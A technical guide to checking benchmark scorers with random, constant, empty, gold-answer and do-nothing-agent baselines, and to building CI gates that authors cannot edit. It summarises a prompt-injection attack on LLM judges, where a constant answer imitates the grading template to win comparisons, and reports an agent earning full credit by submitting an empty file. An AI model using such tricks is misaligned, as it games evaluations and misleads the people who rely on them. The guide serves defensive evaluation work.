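Under another rule, the verdict counts as a confirmed result only if each model, using its ordinary prompt, first does no better than the constant on 200 questions. Otherwise, beating the constant would be weak evidence about the search. Both models met this condition on Financial PhraseBank, with 111 and 127 correct answers against 132 for the constant. Neither met it on BoolQ, where they had 160 and 151 correct answers against 123. The rules also flag any prompt that makes a model give the most common label in at least 90% of its readable answers.

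On Financial PhraseBank, all four prompts from the searches scored above the constant baseline. On Autocast, which the study treated as exploratory because its test set was slightly too small, the prompts scored within 0.7 points of the constant and gave a single label in 93.1% to 96.8% of readable answers. The new prompts beat the old one on both tests, but only the comparison with the constant baseline showed that the improvement was real on Financial PhraseBank and nearly worthless on Autocast.

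These rules are meant for judging models, so a project shouldn't use them to reject a task automatically. A weak model can score below a constant answer on a sound test. One of Xu and Chen's trivial-baseline checks flagged three of seven pipelines that had no planted fault.

### The best of several prompts

The random baseline of 25% suits a single run. If somebody tries ten prompts and reports the best score, luck has ten chances to help. Yauney and Mimno therefore compare the best of t prompts with the best of t random guessers. If F(k) is the probability that one guesser gets at most k of n questions right, then F(k)ᵗ is the probability that none of the t guessers gets more than k right. Their expected best score can be written as

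best-of-t baseline = (1/n) × Σ (1 − F(k)ᵗ), with k running from 0 to n − 1

This takes one line of Python:

```python
from scipy.stats import binom

def best_of(n, p, t):
    return sum(1 - binom.cdf(k, n, p) ** t for k in range(n)) / n
```

For the science task, the baseline rises from 25% to about 27% with 10 prompts and 29% with 200. If the test had only 100 questions, it would rise to about 32% with 10 prompts and 37% with 200.

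Yauney and Mimno applied the baseline to six small models from 2023 and 2024 on 16 tasks, trying 200 choices of demonstration examples in each setting. Of 288 best scores, 255 beat the ordinary random baseline but only 199 beat the stronger one, so 22% of the apparent successes were no better than lucky guessing. They had chosen a hard setting with heavily compressed models. When they reanalysed other researchers' results, which came from better models and ten prompts each, the share fell to 3% to 6%. The stronger baseline therefore matters most for small tests on which models score close to chance.

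The random baseline adjusted for picking the best of t prompts applies only to the data used to choose the prompt. If the prompt was fixed before a single run on separate test questions, the ordinary baseline is correct. Readers also need to know t, which authors often leave out. In a sample of 20 papers from 2023, three reported the best score over several prompts, and only one of those gave the number of prompts tried.

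### Empty answers and free text

An empty string should score 0% on the science task, because the filter finds no letter in it. Any other result means the scorer gives credit for unreadable answers.

Xu and Chen measured how much this can distort scores by planting a fault that made the scorer read every unreadable answer to the survival questions as "A". Qwen3-14B had given a readable answer to only 34.5% of all the multiple-choice questions in that set-up, and the fault raised its overall accuracy by 23.7 points. Repeating the evaluation on fresh questions reproduced the inflated result, because the same scorer handled both sets. Scoring empty answers would have exposed the fault without running a model.

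Some scorers give credit for empty answers by design. According to Xu and Chen, MMLU-Pro's reference scorer picks a random option when a prediction is empty. An empty submission therefore scores about as much as random guessing, so the score doesn't show whether a model guessed or failed to answer.

On free-text tests, an empty answer should score zero under exact match unless some gold answers are also empty. In the development set of SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, the passage doesn't answer about half the questions. An empty response is correct for these, so a model that always gives one should score about 50%.

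Text normalisation can also create empty gold answers by accident. Many scorers remove the articles "a", "an" and "the" before comparing texts. If a contributor removed the science task's filter and added this normalisation, the gold letter A would become an empty string, and an empty response would score 22%.

Substring matching has a similar problem. In Python, an empty string is a substring of every string, so a scorer that checks whether the response occurs in the gold answer gives empty responses 100%. A scorer that checks whether the gold answer occurs in the response avoids this, but a response that lists every option scores 100%. A project should test its scorer with both an empty answer and a list of all the options.

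Overlap metrics give partial credit for the words a response shares with the gold answer. An empty response should score zero, but some programs divide by its length and crash, or skip the question and average over the rest. The check should therefore verify the number of scored questions as well as the average. A fixed phrase made of common words will score slightly above zero, and no simple formula predicts by how much. A practical random baseline answers each question with the gold answer to another question. If these mismatched answers score close to a real model, the metric mostly rewards style or common vocabulary.

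### Tasks scored by likelihood

For a `multiple_choice` task, the prepared answers must be likelihoods instead of text. lm-evaluation-harness includes a `dummy` model that returns random likelihoods, which should score about 25% on a four-option test with plain accuracy.

Equal likelihoods work as a constant baseline because they show how the scorer breaks ties:

| Rule for ties | Score on the science task |
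|---|---|
| Take the first option | 22% |
| Take the last option | 28% |
| Pick at random or split the credit | 25% |
| Accept the gold answer if no other option is more likely | 100% |

lm-evaluation-harness uses a NumPy function that returns the first of several equal maxima, so it gives 22%. The last rule is a serious fault, because a model that can't distinguish between any of the options gets a perfect score. Ties also occur in practice when a model server fails and returns the same number for every request. Under the first rule, such a failure would look like a weak model with a score of 22%.

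Options of different lengths complicate scoring further. A longer text usually has a lower total likelihood, because each additional word multiplies it by a number below one. To compensate, lm-evaluation-harness can also divide each option's log-likelihood by its length in characters. Suppose the options are full words and all four answers to the planet question have a log-likelihood of −10. Mercury then gets −10/7, or −1.43, Venus and Earth get −2, and Mars gets −2.5. Mercury has the highest value, so the scorer marks the question correct, although the equal likelihoods contained no information about planets.

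With length normalisation, the scorer thus picks the longest option in every question when all likelihoods are equal. The expected score is the share of questions whose correct option is the longest, which a script can compute from the data. If question writers phrased the correct answers more carefully than the wrong ones, this share could be 40% or more on a four-option test, and a model could reach that score without knowing the subject. The prepared log-likelihood must be negative, because zero stays zero after division and would test only the rule for ties.

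### Answers graded by a language model

When a language model grades the answers, an irrelevant constant answer should still score zero, but its actual score depends heavily on the text used. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested "null models", programs that return the same text for every question. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a version of GPT-4 compared the null model's answer to each of 805 instructions with a reference model's answer and picked the better one.

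Constant answers containing self-praise or an instruction to choose them won less than 1% of comparisons. The researchers then wrote a constant answer that imitated the layout of the judge's prompt. It told the judge to ignore the real answers and added a fake comparison with an instruction to output nothing and two empty answers. The judge tended to prefer the first of two identical answers, and the fake labels turned this preference into a vote for the null model. The text also worked when the evaluator swapped the order of the two answers.

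This constant had a win rate of 76.8% after AlpacaEval's correction for answer length. An automated search for a better opening raised the rate to 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified model at the time. The search used a public set of other instructions, so keeping the test questions secret would not have prevented the attack. The same method scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, slightly above the best verified models on both.

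The judge in these experiments dates from 2023, so the results may not hold for current judges. Even so, they show that a low score for one harmless constant is weak evidence of a robust judge. A project should test several constants, including an empty answer, a polite but irrelevant paragraph and a text that imitates the grading template. It should repeat the tests whenever the judge model or its prompt changes.

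Later audits found graders that rewarded empty answers, with no trick needed. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined WebArena, which tests agents that use websites. Its judge accepted an empty reply whenever the expected answer was "N/A", so an agent that did nothing passed 4.4% of the tasks. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes an agent in WildClawBench that read the book chapter it had to summarise, submitted an empty file and received full credit.

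### Agents that do nothing

For tasks where a model acts over many steps, the simplest constant baseline is an agent that ends every task immediately. The best-known result comes from tau-bench, where agents serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop. The scorer compares the final state of a database with the expected one. In some tasks, it also checks the agent's replies for required text.

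Zhu and colleagues found that a do-nothing agent passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. Zhu's talk *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* compares the airline result with 35% for o3-mini-high, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025. Tau-bench also reports pass^k, which requires an agent to succeed in all k attempts at a task. Real agents usually score lower as k rises, but an agent that never acts gets the same result every time, so its airline score stays at 38%.

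The agent passed because some customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as canceling a non-refundable ticket for a refund. A competent agent looks up the ticket and refuses, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that does nothing also leaves it unchanged, and the task requires no text that would distinguish the two.

The scoring program worked as written. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) replayed recorded tau-bench conversations through the official scorer. A successful conversation scored 1, and the same conversation scored 0 after one database entry was corrupted. A wrong required answer also scored 0. But an empty conversation passed 5 of the 115 retail tasks (4.3%). Zhu and colleagues found 6%, and a difference between benchmark versions could explain the gap. Since the weakness is in individual tasks, a project should list every task that a do-nothing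 agent passes and have someone read them.

Zhu and colleagues also tested an agent that outputs the entire database. It passed 40% of airline tasks and 9.6% of retail tasks. The extra passes came from tasks where the scorer searched the reply for a short string such as "4", which the full database is bound to contain.

The same team later released a patch. UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist* reports that a do-nothing agent no longer scores as high as 38% with the patch, but doesn't describe the change. The problem may remain in the successor, τ²-bench. According to *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026), version 1.0.0 of March 2026 still scores airline tasks by the database and the required text. That rule alone can't distinguish a justified refusal from inaction. For 112 of the 114 retail tasks, the new version's scoring also includes a language model's check of statements about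 the conversation, but only 40 tasks have any statements to check.

A task author can close the gap by requiring evidence of the work, for example that the agent looked up the ticket and told the customer why it could not be refunded. If that is impractical, the author should report the do-nothing score next to the published results. UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1* includes a requirement to report results for such trivial agents. Of the ten benchmarks Zhu and colleagues assessed, only GAIA, a test of general assistants, met it, by reporting results from a search engine.

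Random agents are useful where an agent that does nothing would fail. *CogArena* (2026) puts agents through psychological experiments on a screen, and its random agent presses a random valid key in every trial. In a first set of runs, random key presses satisfied some scoring criteria too easily, so the developers tightened two criteria, dropped one and replaced another. In 100 new sessions, the random agent met each criterion in fewer than half of its attempts. Its average overall score was still 31.3, partly because the score includes credit for reaching the end of the experiment, which the random agent always does. A real agent that scored 35 would therefore be only slightly better than random key presses.

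## Running the gold answers through the scorer

The gold-answer baseline tests whether the scorer gives credit for correct answers, whereas random and constant answers mostly reveal whether it gives undeserved credit. Gold answers should score 100% on a sound task. If one fails, even a perfect model may be marked wrong on that question.

On a multiple-choice test, running the gold answers through the scorer overlaps with the constant baseline. If constant answers of A, B, C and D each score exactly that letter's share of the gold answers in the science task, the scorer accepts every letter where it should, and submitting the 1,000 bare gold letters adds almost nothing. Gold answers are more informative when placed inside sentences, as real models often write them. They are also essential on tests with open answers such as 14 + 7√2, where no constant is right more than a few times.

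### The procedure

1. Take the answers from a key stored separately from the task's data.
2. Write each answer in the forms that models produce.
3. Insert the text where a model's raw output would enter, before the stop sequences and the extraction filter.
4. Score every question and record whether the scorer accepted the answer, rejected it or returned no verdict.
5. Require 100%, or a written reason for each question that fails.

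In lm-evaluation-harness, the simplest way to do this is to write a stand-in for the model that looks up the answer to each question. This one assumes that every row has an `id` and that `key` maps each `id` to the text of the correct option, such as "Mercury":

```python
from lm_eval.api.model import LM

class GoldModel(LM):
    def __init__(self, key, form):
        super().__init__()
        self.key, self.form = key, form

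    def generate_until(self, requests):
        responses = []
        for request in requests:
            row = request.doc
            position = row["choices"].index(self.key[row["id"]])
            text = self.form.format("ABCD"[position])
            for stop in request.args[1]["until"]:
                text = text.split(stop)[0]
            responses.append(text)
        return responses

    def loglikelihood(self, requests):
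        return [(0.0, True) if r.args[1].strip() == self.key[r.doc["id"]]
                else (-10.0, False) for r in requests]

    def loglikelihood_rolling(self, requests):
        raise NotImplementedError
```

The inner loop cuts the text at each stop sequence. The stand-in has to do this itself because the harness leaves that step to the code that connects to each model.

The `form` argument is a sentence with a gap for the letter. The science task gives these scores:

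| Form | Score |
|---|---|
| `{}` | 100% |
| `The answer is {}.` | 100% |
| `I compared the four options.\nThe answer is {}.` | 100% |
| `{}\n\nQuestion: Which metal is liquid at room temperature?` | 100% |
| `A quick comparison of the options gives {}.` | 22% |

The fourth form imitates a base model that generates another question after its answer, and the default stop sequence removes the extra text. In the last form, the filter always extracts the article "A" as the answer, so only the 220 questions with gold answer A are marked correct.

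Made-up sentences are a poor guide to what models write, so it is better to take stored responses from several model families and replace the answer in each with a gap for the gold answer. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation*, which compares three scorers on Qwen3's answers, shows why one response format is not enough. The prompt asked for a last line beginning "Answer:". Gold answers in that format should all pass the strictest scorer, because it would compare identical strings. But the same scorer rejected most of Qwen3-8B's responses, because the model usually put its answer in a box, as it had been trained to do.

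The opposite problem appeared after training for shorter reasoning, when more responses ended in a line such as "Answer: north" with no box. Math-Verify, the most lenient of the three scorers, can't extract a one-word answer from such a line. A second pass that extracted answers from these lines recovered 129 of 4,000 responses, or 3.2 percentage points.

### Inserting the answer too late

Many scripts skip the first steps of scoring and pass the gold answer straight to the metric. The table below shows what the science task would score under three constructed faults, using the two-line form from the table above. In the last column, the script inserts a copy of the gold field after the filter.

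| Fault | Inserted as raw output | Inserted after the stop sequences | Inserted after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stop sequence is a single line break | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| The filter looks for `[ABC]` | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| 30 gold letters have a trailing space | 97% | 97% | 100% |

The last fault passes the late check because the script copies the space along with the letter.

In the Qwen3-8B example, extraction caused about three-quarters of the gap between the strictest and the most lenient scorer. A check that inserted answers after extraction could have found only the smaller problem, which was in how the scorer compares answers.

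### Correct answers that scorers reject

A scorer can reject an open answer even when comparing it with an identical copy. Hugging Face's *evaluation guidebook* describes such a test on MATH, a set of competition problems with answers in the typesetting notation LaTeX. lm-evaluation-harness used SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, to parse and compare the answers. Only about 94% of the reference answers matched themselves, because SymPy could not parse the others.

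One failure was the half-open interval [0,1), where the parser expected a closing square bracket. Another was an interval containing `\iny`. The guidebook presents both as correct LaTeX that SymPy can't read, but the code for infinity is `\infty`, not `\iny`. A clean-up step that deletes "ft" as an abbreviation for feet probably removed those letters from it. If so, a better parser would not have fixed the second failure.

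A scorer that rejects 6% of correct answers turns a true accuracy of a into roughly 0.94a, so the best models lose the most points. The team's results closely match this estimate. After the fix, the 25 models in the guidebook's comparison gained between 2.0 and 3.1 points. The leading model rose from 47.58% to 50.68%, and the estimate puts its score before the fix at 0.94 × 50.68, or 47.64%.

The fix was to accept an answer if its text matches the reference exactly. This helps models but makes the simplest gold-answer check useless, because identical strings now pass however badly the parser works. The check therefore needs correct answers that are worded differently from the reference.

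Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, generated such answers by rule. The rules make changes that can't affect the meaning, such as adding a full stop or replacing `\frac` with `\dfrac`, which only changes how large a fraction looks. Nobody has to judge the results, because any rejection is an error. Starting from 4,990 gold answers, Xin collected 307,420 verdicts from four scorers and counted only the kinds of answer that each scorer is meant to handle:

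| Scorer | Equivalent answers accepted | Main source of failures |
|---|---|---|
| String normaliser from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | Spaces and punctuation (50.3% of failures) |
| Cascade: exact text, then numbers, then SymPy | 87.3% | Unreduced fractions (52.0%) |
| Math-Verify, default LaTeX setting | 79.9% | Spaces and punctuation (93.0%) |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions only | 53.8% | Spaces and punctuation (74.1%) |

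The failures by answer type are more useful to somebody choosing test forms:

| What differs from the reference | Share rejected |
|---|---|
| Spaces, line breaks or punctuation | Math-Verify plain 50.0%, Math-Verify LaTeX 37.2%, string normaliser 4.4% |
| Markers for mathematical text | Math-Verify plain 48.8%, string normaliser 2.1% |
| Notation for sets | Math-Verify LaTeX 37.5%, cascade returns no verdict |
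| Notation for square roots | String normaliser 35.1%, Math-Verify LaTeX 0.2% |
| Fraction or decimal | String normaliser 25.4%, Math-Verify plain 19.1% |
| Style of brackets | Math-Verify LaTeX 18.7% |
| Unreduced fractions | Math-Verify LaTeX 0.0%, cascade returns no verdict |

The cascade accepted every correct answer for which it returned a verdict. Its only failures were crashes and other errors that produced no verdict, and these need a different fix from a faulty comparison. A script that records only "correct" and "incorrect" would not distinguish the two kinds of failure.

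Xin compares these acceptance rates with the guidebook's 94%, but these rates come from a harder test, because the guidebook compared each answer with an exact copy. The rates also don't show how many of a model's correct answers a scorer would reject, because models don't write every variant equally often. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested three rule-based scorers on real responses from one model. Math-Verify accepted 95% of the correct answers to MATH problems and 88% of those to problems from another collection, Skywork-OR1. The other two scorers accepted 92% and 95% on MATH, and 78% and 86% on Skywork-OR1. All three almost never accepted a wrong answer.

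Rule-based scorers do worse outside mathematics. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that they recognise only 35% to 58% of correct answers to general science questions. According to the survey, *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 226,000 rejected responses and found 38.5% of them correct. This widely quoted figure is therefore a share of the rejections, not of all responses, although *TinyV* itself describes over 38% of model responses as correct answers that the scorer failed to recognise.

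*StudyBench* (2026), which tests whether models can learn from textbooks to solve olympiad problems, has an even lower rate. Its rule-based scorer accepted 739 of 6,720 answers, and a language model then accepted another 1,753 that the rules had rejected. The rules therefore found only 29.65% of all accepted answers. They missed rearranged equations, k written for Boltzmann's constant k_B, and inequalities written as intervals. The rules' true share of correct answers is higher if the language model accepted wrong ones.

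A gold-answer run contains only correct answers, so it can't detect a scorer that accepts too much. Xin also submitted whole-number answers that were wrong by one. The cascade rejected all of them below 10,000 and accepted the rest, because it allows a relative error of 0.01%, which is exactly 1 at 10,000. A numerical task should therefore have a second run with every gold answer raised by one, which should score 0%.

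Equations need a similar control. The old scorer of the Open LLM Leaderboard parsed the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 as the number 0. If it parsed the gold answer the same way, the gold answer would pass, but so would any other equation it reduced to 0.

### Likelihoods and language-model graders

When a task compares the options' likelihoods, the stand-in gives the correct option a log-likelihood of 0, which means a probability of 1, and gives every other option −10. Zero works with or without length normalisation because it stays the highest value after division by any length. A value of −1 could cause a false alarm if, for example, the correct option is "No" and a wrong option has 25 characters. Dividing by length gives −0.5 for "No" and −0.4 for the wrong option, which then scores higher.

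The stand-in compares the option text from the harness with the text in the key. If a contributor changes the options from words to letters, nothing matches and all four options get −10. lm-evaluation-harness then picks the first option every time, so the science task scores 22%. The key or the stand-in has to match the form of the options.

When the grader is a language model, the gold-answer run also tests whether the harness reads the grader's verdict correctly, a step that can fail even when the verdict is correct. The changelog in UK AISI's *MATH* lists an improvement in version 3-A, from May 2026, to how the task extracts the final "yes" or "no" from the grader's text.

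A grader may also reject a correct answer at random, so the check should rerun any gold answer that fails. Suppose the grader wrongly rejects 1% of gold answers, independently on each run. About ten of 1,000 will fail the first run, but the expected number failing three in a row is 1,000 × 0.01³, or 0.001. A question that fails all three almost certainly has a persistent fault, perhaps a reference answer that the grader parses incorrectly.

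A grader that accepts nearly everything can score 100% on the gold answers, so that score is little evidence that the grader is accurate. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a language-model grader accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on MATH-500 and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. On the same test, the rule-based scorer accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematics, erred mostly by being too strict, accepting 2.0% of wrong answers but rejecting 39.2% of correct ones.

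The scorer therefore also needs to be run on wrong answers. Answers taken from other questions are a start, but a plausible mistake, such as the right number with the wrong unit, is a harder test. Adding more graders helps less than it might seem, because they make the same mistakes. By one estimate in the same survey, nine leading graders are worth about two independent votes. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist from UIUC Kang Lab calls for evidence of a grader's accuracy, self-consistency and agreement with people.

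### When the check and the scorer share a wrong key

The procedure takes its answers from a separate key because a check that reads the task's own gold field can't find a mistake in that field. Suppose the science task's data originally stored each answer as a position counted from zero, so Mercury, the third option, was 2. A contributor who thinks the positions count from one converts them to letters with this line:

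```python
row["answer"] = "ABCD"[row["answer"] - 1]
```

The gold answer changes from Mercury to B, which is Mars. Position 0 becomes index −1, which should cause an error, but Python treats −1 as the last item, so every A becomes D. All 1,000 gold answers are now wrong, though each is still a valid letter.

If the gold-answer check reads this field, it submits B for the planet question, the scorer compares B with B, and the task scores 100%. Random answers still score 25%, and the scores for constant answers still match the shares in the data file, because those shares come from the same wrong letters. But a model that answered every question correctly would score 0%.

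With the separate key, the stand-in looks up "Mercury", finds it in third place and submits C. The scorer accepts only B and marks C wrong. The same happens for every question, so the result is 0%.

The reverse mistake is easier to catch. If options are numbered from one in the data but from zero in the harness, the gold label for each of the 280 questions whose correct option comes last points to a nonexistent fifth option. A careful range check finds these labels without a separate answer key.

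The key should contain the text of each answer rather than its letter or position, because those depend on the order of the options and on where the counting starts. It should come directly from the dataset's original release, without passing through the contributor's conversion script. An answer that is wrong in the original release will still pass.

If no independent source exists, somebody can answer 20 questions without seeing the gold letters. A shift that affects every question will show up as near-total disagreement with the gold letters, but 20 questions are far too few to find isolated mistakes.

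### Reference solutions for coding tasks

In a coding task, the gold answer is usually a patch that solves the problem, and the scorer is a set of tests. Several tools can run the patch in place of a model. Harbor, a framework for agent tasks, has an Oracle agent that copies the stored solution into the task's environment and runs it. Harbor's format makes the solution optional, and tasks without one can't be checked this way. Meridian Labs' *Agents and Solvers* describes an `oracle()` solver that does the same for Harbor tasks in Inspect. Under the UIUC checklist, a benchmark should have an oracle that can solve every task.

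Running the reference patch through the scorer once finds defective tests that reject it. This check is especially important when a language model wrote the tests. In one study covered by Gupta and Joshi's survey, 61.9% of the tests that models wrote to repair weak scoring were defective and rejected the reference patch.

Datacurve published DeepSWE, a coding benchmark with 113 tasks from active open-source projects, on 26 May 2026. Each task comes with a reference solution that the agent cannot see. Within days, Kim ran all 113 solutions through the benchmark's own tests (*Auditing DeepSWE*, 2026). The audit took less than an hour on one rented machine and cost less than a dollar.

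In the first run, all 113 solutions failed. Kim suspected the machine before the benchmark, because 113 separate defects were much less likely than one fault in something the tasks shared. DeepSWE starts its test environments with Docker Compose, and the machine had Docker but not the Compose plugin, so every task stopped before reaching its tests. Kim installed the plugin, added a check that clearly reports when it is missing, and ran everything again.

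This time, 109 solutions passed and four failed. The failures were on `langchain-request-coalescing`, `narwhals-rolling-window-suite`, `prometheus-transactional-reload-status` and `skrub-duration-encoding`. Kim reran each alone, in case the tasks had been competing for the machine's resources, and they failed again. The cause remained unknown. The tasks could be broken, their tests could give inconsistent results, or the software they depend on could have changed since Datacurve built the environments.

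The last of these is common in coding tests. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, explains how it happens in SWE-bench, which tests models on fixing real bugs in Python projects. SWE-bench's build files generally don't pin the versions of the packages they install. Two environments built from the same files at different times may therefore differ, and a build fails if a package it needs is no longer available.

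The maintainers do not appear to have replied to Kim directly. The following month, they announced *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) and reported that they had fixed changes in dependencies and removed inconsistent tests "on some tasks". Those are two of Kim's three possible causes, but the announcement doesn't list the repaired tasks, so we can't tell from it what was wrong with the four. The new version also runs the tests in a fresh environment, separate from the one where the agent worked.

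If no solution can pass those four tasks, the highest possible score on the first version was 109/113, or 96.5%. That would lower every model's score by up to 3.5 points but might not change the models' ranking. But a failed reference solution doesn't prove that a task is impossible, because a different solution might pass.

As the first run shows, the pattern of failures is a good place to start. If everything fails, the cause is probably something all the questions share, such as a missing program, a stop sequence or the key. If all the questions with gold answer D fail, the filter is probably at fault. Failures among sets or fractions suggest a problem in the parser, while a few scattered failures suggest faults in individual questions. If different questions fail in each run, something in the scoring is random.

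A pass on every question can also be misleading, because a circular check produces the same result. To test for this, the project can change one answer in the separate key to a wrong option and confirm that exactly one question fails.

### Checking every question

It is tempting to save time by checking a sample. If a share q of the questions has a fault, the probability that n randomly chosen questions include none of them is about

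P = (1 − q)ⁿ

If 3% of questions are faulty, the chance that a sample of 50 includes none of them is 0.97⁵⁰, or 22%. For the science task, where 30 gold letters have a trailing space, the chance is 21%, slightly lower because the sample can't include the same question twice.

| Share of questions with a fault | Chance that 50 questions miss them all | Questions needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
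|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 29 |
| 3% | 22% | 99 |
| 1% | 61% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 2,995 |

The last row is realistic. In Xin's data, sets and intervals made up only 0.1% of the answers from existing tests, so Xin had to add 2,000 artificial answers to study such forms properly. In the DeepSWE audit, a random sample of 20 tasks would have had a 45% chance of missing all four failures.

A sample of 50 would include only one or two of the 30 faulty letters on average, and somebody might correct those and leave the rest. Sampling also saves very little time, because a rule-based scorer can process 1,000 prepared answers in seconds.

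The `--limit` option in lm-evaluation-harness is an even worse way to sample, because it takes the first rows of the file, which may all have the same kind of answer if the file is sorted by subject. EleutherAI recommends the option only for testing a setup.

Checking a sample first can make sense when each question needs a paid grader or hours of computing. The sample should then include every answer type, subject and template, and the project should check the remaining questions over the following nights.

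Some questions will fail for reasons that the project can't fix immediately. For each one, somebody should record the question's identifier, the form of the answer, the result, the reason, and whether the question still counts towards the score. The program can then compare the failures with this list. It should reject a change if any question not on the list fails, and flag an entry for removal if its question passes again. The recorded reason should be specific enough for the next person to test, such as "the parser can't read half-open intervals" rather than "known scorer problem".

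The project should also publish any exclusions. SWE-bench Verified is a 500-task selection from SWE-bench, and Epoch AI reports on its page for the benchmark that it uses only the 484 tasks it validated on its own machines. Leaving out 16 of 500 tasks can move a score by up to about 3 percentage points, so a project that excludes questions from an existing test should raise the task version.

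## Combining the checks into a rule for accepting changes

An acceptance gate is the fixed set of checks that a change must pass before a project merges it. A project can run every check described so far and still accept faulty changes if, for example, it treats a crashed check as passed or lets the author edit the expected results.

### Order, failures and exceptions

Cheap checks should come first, and each check should follow the ones it depends on. Comparing demonstrations with test questions is pointless if the harness can't load the split. This order suits the science task:

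| Check | What it needs | If it fails | Who may grant an exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed files, syntax, schema, rules across fields | The submitted files | Blocks | Nobody |
| References, row count, rendering of every row | The data | Blocks | Nobody |
| Test questions among the demonstrations | Data and prompts | Blocks | Nobody |
| Near-duplicates among the demonstrations | Data | Warns | A reviewer who has read the pairs |
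| Comparison with the old version | Both versions | Blocks if the task version stayed the same | A maintainer |
| Random, constant and empty answers | The scorer | Blocks | A maintainer |
| Gold answers | The scorer and a separate key | Blocks | A maintainer, for one question at a time |
| Rescoring of stored responses | Saved model output | Warns | A reviewer who has read the changed verdicts |
| Review by a language model or an expert | Money or time | Warns | A maintainer |

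"Nobody" means that a project should correct a bad rule in a separate proposal instead of waiving it.

Checks that don't depend on each other should all run, even after one has failed. Scoring prepared answers takes seconds, so stopping at the first failure would save little time, and a contributor whose task has three faults would need three attempts to find them all. Only expensive checks, such as those that use a paid grader, should wait until the rest have passed.

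A check should block a merge only if sound changes almost never fail it. If a gate has 20 independent checks and each wrongly stops 1% of sound changes, together they stop 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, and maintainers soon get used to overriding the gate. A search for near-duplicates raises too many false alarms to block anything, so it should only warn. A change that triggers a warning should still wait until a named person has written down why the warning doesn't matter.

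That person should not be the author. GitHub, the site where many projects review changes, lets a project define a ruleset, which lists the conditions for merging and the people who may bypass them. According to GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*, a project can also require approval from someone other than the last person to edit the proposal. A bypass is too broad for most exceptions because it isn't limited to one failed check. A list of exceptions that the gate reads is better, with each entry naming the task, the check, the expected result and the reason. An entry for BoolQ could record the expected score for always answering "yes", with the reason that "yes" is the more common answer in the source data.

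### Why a crashed check counts as a failure

A crashed check provides no evidence that the change is sound. A crash is easiest to mistake for a pass when the desired score is low. For example, an empty answer should score 0% on the science task, so if the data fails to load and the script reports zero correct answers, the check appears to pass. The script should therefore report a pass only if 1,000 questions were scored and none were correct.

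The platform that runs the checks can introduce the same mistake. GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks* lists "skipped" among the successful results. GitHub skips a job when another job it depends on fails, and the skipped job may not block the merge. Suppose the science task's gate has a `static` job that checks the file and a `baselines` job that depends on `static`, and the project requires only `baselines`. A file that doesn't parse fails `static`, so GitHub skips `baselines` and may allow the merge, even though a subtle fault in the filter would fail `baselines` and block the change.

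The remedy is a final job that always runs and accepts only successes:

```yaml
gate:
  needs: [static, baselines]
  if: always()
  runs-on: ubuntu-latest
  steps:
    - run: test "$STATIC" = success && test "$BASELINES" = success
      env:
        STATIC: ${{ needs.static.result }}
        BASELINES: ${{ needs.baselines.result }}
```

The project then requires `gate` instead of `baselines`. The `gate` job needs the two comparisons as well as the `always()` condition, because with `always()` alone it would run after a failure and succeed.

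If a path filter makes GitHub skip a whole workflow, the workflow's required checks stay pending and block the merge indefinitely. A required gate should therefore run on every proposal and include the test for whether any task changed.

### Why expected values come before the run

The gate should store the expected values before the checks are run, because people can find a reason to accept almost any result once they have seen it. If random answers score 20% on the science task instead of the expected 25%, a contributor might suggest that the questions are unusual or the band is too narrow. The stored values for this task are 1,000 questions, 25% for random answers and the band around that score, at most 29% for always answering with the same letter, 0% for empty answers and 100% for gold answers.

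Repeated runs create a similar problem. Suppose a faulty filter loses a fifth of the gold answers, so random answers score 20% on average. The band for one run starts at 20.9%, but a single run lands inside it about 24% of the time. If the contributor can retry with new seeds, the chance that at least one of five runs passes is 75%. Fixing the seed and averaging 100 runs prevents this. A rerun is reasonable when something unrelated to the change, such as a lost connection, spoiled the first run. The log should then keep both results.

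Legitimate changes can alter the expected values too. If a contributor wants to add 200 questions to the science task, somebody else should first approve the new row count in a separate proposal.

### Keeping the gate out of the author's hands

An author who can edit the gate can make any change pass, and may do so without meaning to cheat. For example, if the gold answers score 97%, the quickest way to get the change accepted is to add the 30 failures to the list of known problems. The protected files therefore have to include the scripts, the schema, the expected values, the separate answer key, the stored responses and the list of exceptions.

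GitHub's usual trigger for checks, `pull_request`, takes the workflow from the proposal, so an author can edit the workflow that checks their own change. The `pull_request_target` trigger, described in GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target*, takes the workflow from the project's default branch instead. Since 8 December 2025, it does so even for proposals aimed at another branch, so an old branch can no longer supply an outdated workflow, according to GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025).

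That trigger can give the workflow access to passwords and permission to write to the repository, on the assumption that only the project's own code runs. A gate has to fetch the contributor's files, but it must treat them only as data. Because a malicious template can run commands if a program renders it carelessly, the job that renders prompts should have no passwords or write access.

The trigger protects the workflow but not the other files that the gate reads. For those, a project can name code owners, whose approval GitHub then requires for changes to certain folders:

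```
/tasks/    @example/contributors
/gate/     @example/maintainers
/.github/  @example/maintainers
```

GitHub reads this list from the branch that the proposal would change, so authors can't make themselves owners in the same proposal. The list needs an owner too, and the last line provides one if the list is in the `.github` folder. Two rules in GitHub's *About code owners* can undo this protection. The last matching line takes precedence, so adding `* @example/contributors` at the bottom would make that team the owner of every folder. GitHub also skips any line with a syntax error, which could leave a folder without an owner.

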